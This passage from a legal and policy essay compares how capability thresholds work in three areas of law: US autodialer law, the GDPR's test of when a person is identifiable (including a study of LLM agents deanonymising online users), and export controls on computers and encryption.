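Two other appeals courts soon adopted a firmer rule. In *King v. Time Warner Cable* (2018), an automated system had called Araceli King 163 times about another customer's bill, mostly after she had asked for the calls to stop. The trial judge, relying on an FCC press release about the 2015 order, found that the system met the "low bar" for an autodialer. He awarded King triple damages for 153 of the calls, a total of $229,500.

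The Second Circuit vacated the judgment, holding that "capacity" refers to what a device can currently do without any modification to its hardware or software. This includes features that are present but switched off, but not features that someone would have to add. The court reasoned that an employer looking for someone with the capacity to do engineering work would consider a qualified engineer who needs some instruction, but not a person who has yet to earn the degree.

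The court's best argument was that a device with only theoretical potential cannot cause the problem Congress wanted to prevent until it gains the actual ability, so little is lost by waiting until then to regulate it. This is persuasive for nuisance calls, because the recipient can collect damages for each one. It would be much less persuasive if the first use could cause a disaster, because by then it would be too late to prevent the harm.

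The judges could not tell from the evidence what it would take for Time Warner's system to autodial, so they sent the case back to the trial court. They accepted that courts applying this rule might still have to investigate, case by case, how much effort it takes to activate a device's potential.

The Third Circuit had reached essentially the same conclusion three days earlier in *Dominguez v. Yahoo*. A Yahoo service that texted users when they received an email had sent Bill Dominguez 27,800 messages, according to Locke Lord's *Third Circuit Limits ATDS Definition* (2018). At $500 each, they would have been worth $13.9 million in damages. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Dominguez could no longer rely on the service's "latent or potential capacity" and had to show that it could already work as an autodialer. He failed because the evidence quoted in Balch & Bingham's *Third Circuit Applies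 ACA on ATDS Issue Requiring Present Capacity* (2018) indicated that the service texted only numbers that a user had entered by hand.

One of his experts also argued that all computers can generate random numbers, which the court quickly rejected, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. The argument is technically hard to fault. As the FCC had pointed out in its brief, generating sequential numbers can be as simple as repeatedly adding one. But if that were enough, nearly every computer connected to a phone line would have the present capacity to autodial, and the definition would again be too broad, even if no one modified anything. A test of current functions therefore works only if it covers what a system does as built, rather than what its processor could compute.

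### The Commission's reply about evasion

The FCC's lawyers had anticipated the objection that its reading was too broad, and argued that a narrower reading would be easy to evade. Many telemarketing systems let users turn autodialing on and off in software, and the person who receives a call cannot see which setting was used. If liability depends on the setting, a consumer may be unable to allege enough facts even to start a lawsuit.

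The Commission also denied that anyone could separate a device's present abilities from its potential ones. A user might press a button, choose an option on a configuration screen, download a plug-in, replace the manufacturer's software or attach a mechanical dialing rig, and the Commission thought these changes differed only in degree.

Under King, a feature that the user has switched off still counts, which addresses part of this concern. But a seller could remove the feature and offer it as a separate download. Installing it would take the user perhaps a minute longer, and the system as sold would no longer be an autodialer. Firearms companies had a similar incentive to sell an unfinished receiver and its drilling guide in separate boxes. The 2015 order ruled that companies could not escape the Act by dividing ownership of the equipment between them, but King did not address sellers that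 divide the software.

A legislature could deal with the difficulty of proof without widening the definition. For example, it could require callers to keep records of their settings, or presume that autodialing was on unless the caller shows otherwise.

### When modification becomes trivial

These cases show how a test based on ease of conversion fails. The test singles out specialised equipment only while conversion is difficult. Once anyone can convert an ordinary phone with an app, it covers every phone, and a court needs another limit. The D.C. Circuit relied on how broadly the definition would apply, and the court in King relied on the device's current functions.

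O'Rielly had proposed looking at actual use. The Act prohibits making a call "using" an autodialer, which he took to mean that the caller must have used the equipment as one. On this reading, it would hardly matter if "capacity" covered every smartphone, because an app nobody had downloaded could not lead to liability. The D.C. Circuit recognised this but did not rule on it, because the challengers had not raised it. But a test based on use alone fits the definition awkwardly. King recounts that industry representatives asked Congress to define autodialers by their use, and a House committee declined.

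The table compares how the three readings would treat different devices.

| Device | Change needed to autodial | FCC's 2015 order | King | O'Rielly's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office dialer with the feature off | Alter a setting | Covered | Covered | Covered only for calls made with the feature on |
| Ordinary smartphone | Download an app | Covered, as the D.C. Circuit read the order | Not covered until someone installs the app | Covered only for calls made with the app |
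| Rotary phone | Rebuild it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The smartphone is the difficult case because almost anyone can easily make the change, as with fine-tuning some AI models. A drafter who expects a modification to become trivial has to decide in advance whether the rule should then cover everything and, if not, what other limit should apply.

### Narrowing the function

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) also limited the definition, by narrowing what the equipment must have the capacity to do. Noah Duguid had sued over text messages from Facebook's login-alert system. The parties disputed the definition's grammar. If the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applies only to "produce", then any machine that stores numbers and dials them is an autodialer. If it also applies to "store", the machine must use a number generator whether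 it stores the numbers or produces them.

The justices unanimously adopted the second reading, although the FCC's brief had argued that it makes little sense because storing a number does not involve a generator. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote, in a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog, that Duguid's reading would "take a chainsaw to these nuanced problems when Congress meant to use a scalpel". That reading would have covered virtually all modern mobile phones, so their owners could have faced liability for speed dialing or automatic replies. Breadth again counted against a reading, though this one concerned the function a device must perform rather than the word "capacity".

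The two limits depend on each other. According to Troutman Pepper's *A Chainsaw, Rather than a Scalpel* (2021), the Court described the necessary feature of an autodialer as the "capacity" to use a number generator, so the disputed word is still part of the test. An app can add a number generator to a smartphone as easily as any other feature, so if "capacity" still had the FCC's 2015 meaning, every smartphone would remain an autodialer after Duguid.

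### Rulings since 2025

Lower courts have mostly continued to read the definition narrowly. In September 2025 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against the National Republican Congressional Committee. JD Supra's *TCPA Turnstile* reports that plaintiffs there must allege facts showing that the equipment generated a list of phone numbers randomly or sequentially. In August 2026 a federal court in Missouri dismissed a woman's claim that Woods Basement Systems had used an autodialer to call and text her dozens of times. According to TCPAWorld's *Not an Autodialer* (2026), the court held that a system that stores numbers and dials them cannot qualify as an autodialer.

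TCPAWorld's *Implausible ATDS Claims Against Debt Collector Tossed* (2026) mentions a handful of recent exceptions, in which courts suggested that signs of mass messaging, such as the short numbers companies use to send texts, might be enough for a claim to proceed. But it reports that a Texas court rejected that approach in February 2026, finding it "implausible" that a debt collector would use an autodialer. That inference is reasonable, since a debt collector wants to reach particular people and would gain little from dialing random numbers.

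The FCC is also less able to restore a broad reading by itself. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that the Commission's interpretations of the Act do not bind federal trial courts in private lawsuits. Judges must now decide for themselves whether an interpretation is correct (Skadden, 2026). A new order extending "capacity" to software that a user might add would therefore apply in a private lawsuit only if the court agreed with it.

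The definition therefore excludes much of the equipment that businesses now use. By 2003, telemarketers had found calling from lists more cost-effective than random dialing, and a machine that only calls from a list usually falls outside the Act's definition of an autodialer. TCPAWorld reports that lawsuits under the Act rose sharply in 2026, while autodialer claims were close to an all-time low. According to Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit Issues First-in-the-Nation Appellate Court Decision* (2026), most plaintiffs now rely instead on the Act's prerecorded-message and do-not-call rules. Those claims do not require proof of what the caller's equipment had the capacity to do.

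## Data protection law: when a person is identifiable

The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about anyone whom somebody could realistically identify. Its test for this refers both to the technology available at the time and to technological developments. Neither the Gun Control Act nor the Telephone Consumer Protection Act specifies which year's technology a court should assume when applying its definition.

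The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an "identified or identifiable natural person". An organisation that decides why and how to process such data, called a controller, must have a lawful ground for the processing, inform people of who will receive their data, and give them access to it on request. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, because it exists to protect people from what others might do with information about them. If nobody can connect a medical record to a patient, researchers can learn from it at little risk to the patient.

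A person can be identified without being named. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, describes identification in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as distinguishing someone from others in a way that makes different treatment possible. For example, if several people on a street wear black suits and several walk dogs, but only one does both, a description that mentions the suit and the dog identifies that person.

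### Recital 26

Someone with unlimited time and access could trace almost any record to a person, so the definition of an identifiable person needs a limit. The GDPR sets this limit in Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Only "means reasonably likely to be used" count, whether by the controller or by another person. The factors for judging this include "the costs of and the amount of time required for identification", taking into account "the available technology at the time of the processing and technological developments".

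This is a practicability test with cost as one of its factors. Like ATF's list of eight factors for "readily", it assigns no weights or figures to the factors. The EDPB adds that, for data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality but need not be zero. It also reads "technological developments" as reasonably foreseeable ones, so a data holder has to consider tools that do not exist yet.

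The EDPB also compares the cost of identifying someone with the value of the result to whoever does it. A blackmailer might spend $500 to learn one name when an advertiser might not spend that much to learn one customer's hobby, so no fixed sum could mark the limit under this approach. But the EDPB warns data holders against arguing that nobody has a motive, since motives are hard to prove and can change.

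### Breyer and disproportionate effort

The leading case on how much effort to identify a person is too much is *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2016. It interpreted the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with a very similar recital. German federal websites logged each visit, including the pages viewed, the search terms entered and the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet). Breyer sued to stop them from storing his IP address.

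His IP address was dynamic, meaning that it changed with each new connection. The government could not tell from the address who he was, but his internet provider could. German lawyers disagreed about whether the address was personal data. On an "objective" view it was, because someone could identify him. On a "relative" view it was personal data for the provider but not for the government, which lacked the information needed to identify him.

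The CJEU held that a person can be identifiable even if no single organisation holds all the identifying information, but only if combining it is a means that someone is reasonably likely to use. This condition is not met if the law prohibits identification, or if identification "requires a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and manpower", so that the risk is insignificant in reality. The Court took this limit from its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule. In a passage quoted by the media-law blog Inforrm (2016), he reasoned that without such a limit one could always imagine some hypothetical way of obtaining the missing data. The same objection applies to a definition of AI capability based on what is possible in principle.

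German law did not allow the provider to give Breyer's name directly to the website operator. But the CJEU noted that after a cyberattack the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could obtain the name from the provider. It left the German court to verify that this route existed. If it did, the addresses were personal data for the operator.

The Court did not estimate the cost of this route or how often anyone would use it. Because a procedure was available after an attack, every visitor's address counted as personal data, even if nobody would ever suspect that visitor. "Reasonably likely" seems to require less than the phrase suggests. Because the Court decided the case on legal access, the judgment gives little guidance on how much time or money would be disproportionate.

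The broad definition did less harm here than it could have in the autodialer cases, because data that fall under it can still be used lawfully. In the same judgment, the CJEU held that Germany could not categorically prevent website operators from storing visitors' data to keep their sites running. National law had to allow that interest to be weighed against the visitors' rights.

### One dataset, two holders

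*Breyer* left some doubt about whether the same data could be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that they can be. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had taken over the rescue of Banco Popular in 2017. It then invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. In 2019 it sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Each carried a random code, and only the SRB could match the codes to names.

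Five complaints followed because the SRB had not told commenters that Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed with the complainants and argued that coded data are always personal as long as a key exists somewhere. The CJEU rejected that argument. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They would not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information.

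The SRB still lost on the duty to inform, and the CJEU set aside a lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour. As the EDPB recounts, a controller must inform people when it collects their data, so only the controller's ability to identify them at that moment matters. The SRB could identify them, and whether Deloitte could later do so was irrelevant. A test that depends on the actor therefore also needs a rule about whose ability to identify people counts for each duty. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid telling people about a transfer by arguing that the recipient could not identify them.

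The EDPB's draft works through other arrangements.

| Situation | Whose means count |
|---|---|
| An agency analyses customer records on a retailer's behalf | The retailer's, even when judging the agency's position |
| A hospital gives coded records to an independent research institute | For the institute, its own |
| A business partner cannot identify anyone but could easily hire someone who can | The partner's, including the hired expert's |
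| A public body issues a press release | The readers', including investigative journalists |
| A media company with poor network security shares data that hackers could intercept | The recipient's and, separately, the hackers' |

The relative test is narrower than the objective one mainly when few people have access to the data. Someone who publishes data has to consider the most capable people likely to read them, so the two tests then give nearly the same result. The EDPB goes further and regards data as personal for both the holder and the recipient if the holder is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, even if the holder could never identify anyone.

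Any test based on reasonable means is hard to apply to criminals. Under Breyer, a means that the law prohibits does not count as reasonable, but a prohibition may not stop a hacker abroad. The EDPB therefore assumes that people will obey the law unless evidence, such as weak enforcement or past breaches in similar situations, shows otherwise. A recipient's contractual promise not to identify anyone does not count as a legal prohibition here, although it can support technical protections.

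### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed writing the relative test into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It published the package on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. Under the proposed text, quoted in National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information also would not become personal for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient has means reasonably likely to be used".

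The second part was the most disputed. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that it went beyond the SRB ruling, in which the CJEU had said that impersonal data can become personal once they reach a recipient with the means to identify someone. National Law Review argues that they gave that statement too much weight. Their concern is still reasonable, because the proposed sentence appears to let a company that cannot identify anyone treat its data as anonymous while preparing to sell them to a company that can.

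The proposal would also have let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stop being personal for certain organisations, as Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* explains. Such criteria could give data holders firmer guidance than a list of factors does.

On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), reports that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when coded data are personal. The firm sees this as reflecting the SRB ruling. The privacy group noyb expects a much larger change. It fears that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data are personal, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

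Neither version was law in November 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their position. Any change could affect more than the GDPR, because other EU laws use its definitions. In *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, Ponce Del Castillo (2026) gives the example of the Platform Work Directive, whose rules on automated monitoring of workers rely on GDPR concepts.

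### The cost of identifying someone

While the institutions negotiated over the wording, identification became much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can work out who is behind an online profile. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description of each user. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 per cent), and 90 per cent of the names it proposed were right.

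A second test used interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, as far as the researchers could tell by checking the matches by hand. The researchers also ran larger tests in which the model had to match profiles from a fixed pool of candidates, and compared the results with those of an older statistical method.

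| Test | People to identify | Correctly identified | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, open web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists, open web | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn profiles matched to Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45.1% | 99% |
| The same, with the older method | 987 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Reddit users matched across film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

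Each attempt on the open web cost between $1 and $4, and those two tests together cost less than $2,000. The cost per success was therefore about $1.50 to $6 for a Hacker News user and about $4 to $15 for a scientist. These figures exclude the work of building the agent and checking its answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours to do what the agent did in minutes. They did not time any investigators, so the size of the saving is uncertain, but hours of skilled work would ordinarily cost far more than $4.

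They attribute the change to lower cost rather than superhuman ability, since a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. This matters because, under Breyer, data fall outside the law if identifying the person would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and manpower. The clues may have been in the text for years, but it is now harder for a holder of the data to argue that nobody would go to the trouble of following them up.

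The results probably overstate the risk to people who take care to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had disclosed their identities, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users' edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The model's success also depended heavily on the available data. On the film forums, at 90 per cent precision, it matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

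A low success rate does not make a dataset anonymous, however. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous as a whole only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If an agent can reliably identify nine of 33 people, the dataset as a whole is not anonymous, although the holder could separate the other 24 people's records and treat them differently. It is less clear how reliable the answers must be, because the EDPB requires them to be precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person from others but gives no percentage. This matters for the interview test, where two of the eleven names appeared to be wrong.

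### Data that someone has already judged anonymous

An organisation may have removed names from its records years ago, concluded correctly that nobody could realistically restore them, and stopped applying the GDPR. Under the EDPB's draft, if the chance of identification later becomes more than insignificant, the data are personal again and the controller is accountable for processing them. This can happen even if the organisation has only kept the file. To keep using the data, it would need a lawful ground for the processing or would have to anonymise them more thoroughly.

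The EDPB describes regular reassessment as good practice, not as a duty. But a careful holder has little choice but to reassess, because data can become personal whether or not anyone has checked. The draft does not expect organisations that assessed their data under the previous guidance, a 2014 opinion, to repeat the assessment. This probably protects them only from the change in guidance, because the statement about advancing technology contains no exception for older datasets. The EDPB could still revise both passages after the public consultation, which ran until 30 October 2026 according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

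Reassessment is less useful once data are public. The publisher can delete its copy, but other people may have downloaded the file, and each of them would have to notice that its legal status had changed. Those who want to identify people in it have no reason to cooperate. The reference to foreseeable technology therefore matters most at release, when the publisher can still withhold the data.

### Should the test change with technology?

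The main reason for a test that changes with technology is that the risk of identification changes with it too. If an AI agent can identify a scientist from a redacted interview for a few dollars, the scientist is equally exposed whether the publisher redacted it last month or ten years ago. If the GDPR had tied its standard to the tools available when the EU adopted it in 2016, courts would have to ignore methods that are now cheap and widely available. The GDPR could then have the same problem as US autodialer law, which doesn't cover much of today's equipment.

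But holders also need to know their duties in advance, and this test makes that difficult. An organisation's obligations can depend on software it has never used and on information that strangers hold. Two companies with identical files might reach opposite conclusions in good faith and learn which was right only when a regulator investigates. The uncertainty can also benefit companies. If they make the first assessment themselves and regulators check few of those assessments, a vague standard may let many companies treat personal data as anonymous, much as noyb fears.

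Uncertainty can also discourage anonymisation. *Context Is Not a Loophole* (2026), a commentary on the EDPB's draft, warns that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep processing personal data. This is plausible, because anonymising usually makes data less useful, and an organisation has less reason to accept that loss if the legal benefit may not last. The people in the data would then be easier to identify than under a more predictable rule.

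The EDPB lets data holders choose between two methods of deciding whether data is anonymous. Under the "contextual approach", they assess what each relevant organisation could do with the data. Under the "simplified approach", they ignore differences in capability between organisations. This is easier and gives more confidence in a finding of anonymity, but it may lead holders to treat data as personal, and accept the duties that follow, when the law does not require it. Under either method, a finding may stop being correct over time.

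A legislature could reduce that problem without tying the law to a particular technology. It could let an assessment stay valid for a set period, such as two years, unless the holder learns of a new identification method. A regulator could also publish a list of methods it considers reasonably likely to be used, and give holders time to adapt before each addition takes effect. Both arrangements would leave some people exposed during the delay. That may be acceptable for film preferences, but much less so for the names of informants, where a single identification could get someone killed.

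## Export controls on computers and encryption

US export controls on computers used a numerical limit, whereas the GDPR leaves data holders to judge what current technology can do. Exporters needed a licence to send a computer to certain countries if its theoretical speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), was above the limit. Officials kept raising the limit as computers became faster. It was a proxy threshold, as are the limits on training compute that later rules applied to AI models and their weights.

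Fast computers are dual-use. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, mentions uses ranging from weather forecasting to simulating nuclear explosions. According to the study, controls were fairly simple before the 1990s because only a few supercomputers existed and US firms made almost all of them. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturing countries, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries.

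The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that licensed dual-use exports, defined a supercomputer as any computer rated at 1,500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. To find the rating, a manufacturer calculated how fast each processing element could do arithmetic, adjusted that rate for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results. This required only the computer's design, so the manufacturer didn't need to know who would buy it or why.

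### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

In 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. Western Europe and Japan were in Tier 1 and could buy computers of any speed without a licence. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Tier 4 states, which the US accused of supporting terrorism, could buy almost nothing.

The first two thresholds in the table defined a supercomputer for export purposes generally. The thresholds from 1996 onwards are the levels above which a sale to a Tier 3 country needed a licence. Each date is the date of the announcement or the official notice.

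| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Machine or forecast behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | First definition in this series |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | No machine named; agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users | Workstations with several fast microprocessors |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Rapid technological change in general |
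| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Mass-market processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | Eight-processor computer rated at 26,000, expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | No single machine identified |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Server with 32 Intel Itanium processors |
| April 2006 | MTOPS replaced | Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts |

In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions to the threshold for computer exports since 1993. The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, equivalent to doubling about every ten months. Most of the increase came between August 2000 and January 2002, when the threshold rose almost sevenfold.

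For a few years the threshold also depended on the user. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), a civilian company in a Tier 3 country could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but a military laboratory needed one for anything above 2,000. This is in principle a sensible way to target a dual-use product, but exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which GAO considered particularly difficult in China.

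Some buyers got around the distinction. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers in breach of the licensing rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre only after two years of negotiations. The government dropped the distinction in August 2000 and used one threshold for all Tier 3 buyers.

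### What makes a computer controllable

The 1996 thresholds drew on *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart for the Departments of Commerce and Defense. Its central idea was controllability, meaning whether a government can in practice keep a type of computer away from a buyer. A supplier can keep track of a huge machine that it sells directly to a few customers and has to maintain for them, but not a small one that dealers sell by the thousand. No one can stop a buyer from assembling a similar small machine from widely sold parts, either.

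A threshold is therefore enforceable only if it is above the speed of computers that are widely sold or that people can build from cheap parts. To be useful, it must also be no higher than the speed that military users such as weapons designers need, because a higher threshold would not hinder them.

In 1996 there was still a gap between the computing performance expected to become widely available and the performance needed for many strategic applications, although it was likely to shrink. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, a September 1998 report with the same main title as the later one, the study raised concerns about whether the government could keep controlling exports of fast computers as the technology advanced. The Bureau of Export Administration expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years. It also found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS and above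 had "a significant number of strategic applications". The 1996 thresholds were 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3 and 10,000 MTOPS for all buyers in Tier 2.

Controllability is a practicability test that depends on what the regulator could do, whereas the practicability tests in firearms and data protection law depend on what the person with the object or the data could do. A computer can therefore fail the controllability test even if it is extremely useful to a weapons designer.

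Goodman and Wolcott revisited the question in 1998 with Patrick Homer. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* examines whether three premises behind the controls still held: that some important military problems could not be solved properly without fast computers, that some countries of concern had the scientific and military means to pursue such work, and that features of the computers made effective control possible. A licence requirement at a given speed achieves little unless all three are true. Refusing to sell a computer to a country gains little if the country lacks the experts to use it or can buy it elsewhere.

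### Foreign availability

US law already had a narrower version of this idea. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a product had foreign availability if controlled countries could get it without restriction from sources outside the United States. According to GAO, the foreign supply had to be large enough, and comparable enough in quality, to make the US controls ineffective. Foreign availability was a ground for lifting a control, since a ban that only moves a sale from an American company to a Japanese one costs the American company money without protecting anyone.

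Tests of foreign availability and controllability can give different results. In 1998 GAO found that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. Russia, China and India had built fast computers of their own, but GAO believed these had limited capabilities. The case for relaxing the 2,000 limit was therefore weak under the statutory test. This does not refute *Building on the Basics*, because American computers can become uncontrollable without foreign competition if enough are in circulation. Resale, smuggling or home-built equivalents would be evidence of that, but GAO thought the study had not supplied enough.

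Congress tried to make the executive branch do this analysis. Under a defence law for 1998, a President who wanted to raise the threshold had to report on the foreign availability of computers between the old and new levels, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable", so officials had great freedom to decide when a computer had become too common to control.

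The President's December 2001 report on the increase to 190,000 MTOPS predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or did not plan to make one. A market research firm told GAO that nobody had shipped any in the first quarter of 2002.

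The prediction had come from a coalition of computer companies that had written to ask for the change. Its representatives told Defense Department officials that such servers would flood the market. The Commerce Department could have formally studied foreign availability, but its officials said they had not done so because industry had made its case informally. Defense officials told GAO that the level was "driven by the market" and by what the government believed it could control, not by military uses.

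The Commerce Department replied that GAO had missed the main point. It said that even if the servers were late, Intel was producing the processors in volume, and buyers could link smaller computers together to get the same power. This is reasonable, because a threshold for finished computers means little if the parts are freely available. But it concerns computers that buyers build themselves, and the President's report had justified the new level by citing a product that hardly existed.

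GAO had found similar weaknesses two years earlier. *Export Controls* (2000) compared the President's August 2000 report with the 1998 study and found the President's report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. The agency responsible for that part told GAO it lacked the resources for its own review. Officials had chosen 28,000 MTOPS because it was slightly above the speed of the eight-processor computer they expected early the following year.

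### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

By 2000, the threshold for a single computer no longer limited how much computing power a buyer could assemble, because buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. GAO reported that people had used readily available components to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

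However, a cluster's rating overstates its usefulness. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate. Staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand because they had no vendor software to do it. Turning cheap computers into a fast one therefore took mostly skilled labour, which MTOPS did not measure. A Defense Department study in October 2001 concluded that clusters could not match the overall performance of stand-alone systems from US vendors.

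Some officials in the Defense Department thought clusters had made all controls on fast computers ineffective, while other officials believed that countries of concern still faced significant obstacles. The State Department accepted that clustering often required specialised software, but did not expect this to stop a determined buyer, and added that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing such software. The two sides were partly answering different questions, because a cluster can be much worse than a supercomputer and still be good enough for a weapons programme that can wait longer for results.

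MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of single computers. According to GAO, it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor and memory. Cheap processors had also gained multimedia features that operated on short numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 rule, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, explains that counting these operations could overstate a computer's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. MTOPS therefore treated ordinary computers as equivalent to specialised ones that mattered much more for national security.

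The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on long numbers (64 bits or more) and weights the result by type of processor. A vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, has a weight of 0.9. Any other processor has a weight of 0.3. For a computer whose processors are all of one type:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak speed

The 2006 threshold was 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS, a unit based on trillions of operations per second. Peak speed was multiplied by 0.9 for vector computers and by 0.3 for clusters of ordinary processors, so a vector computer reached the threshold at about 0.83 teraFLOPS and a cluster at 2.5. The Bureau described the 0.3 as a rough approximation of how the two types compared over a range of applications.

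The agency chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters built from commodity parts already appeared on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. It was explicitly looking for a class of computers it could still control. This made the rule more enforceable, but a measure designed around what a regulator can control may no longer capture what is dangerous. For example, the rule exempts a cluster running at 2 teraFLOPS even if it can do a weapons designer's calculations.

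The 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on the new measure in December 2005. They agreed to raise the threshold again in December 2009, according to a later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

### Key lengths

Encryption controls also used a number, the length of the key, but cheaper computing affected it differently. A key is the secret string of bits needed to read an encrypted message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, which makes it more expensive to find the right one by trying them all. The US government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages, so it restricted exports of products with long keys more tightly than exports of weaker products with short keys.

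In the early 1990s, companies could export ordinary software with 40-bit keys fairly easily. The government treated stronger encryption as a munition until the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial products under the dual-use rules. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in the 1970s and banks used widely, also had 56-bit keys.

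In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that a machine built for less than $250,000 could break DES. The machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try every key in around nine days and would find the right one in four or five days on average. At the same speed, it could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Six months later the machine, working with nearly 100,000 computers over the internet, found another DES key in less than a day.

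Nearly all the cost was in building the machine, so using it to read a single message would have cost up to $250,000. In a year of continuous use, it could find about 80 keys, at roughly $3,000 each before electricity and staff. A 56-bit key could no longer protect a bank from a well-funded criminal group, though it would still keep most people from reading a private letter.

Cheaper computing therefore made the exempt products less useful, and both controls came to affect many more legitimate buyers. The supercomputer threshold started to cover ordinary machines that nobody had meant to restrict. Encryption products below the limit stopped protecting their users, so ordinary customers wanted products above it.

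The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) introduced new licensing policies for some general-purpose products that did not let the authorities recover keys. At the end of that year the agency allowed most exports of 56-bit products after a single review. On 14 January 2000 it published *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which let companies sell products with keys of any length to non-government customers in most countries, usually after a technical review.

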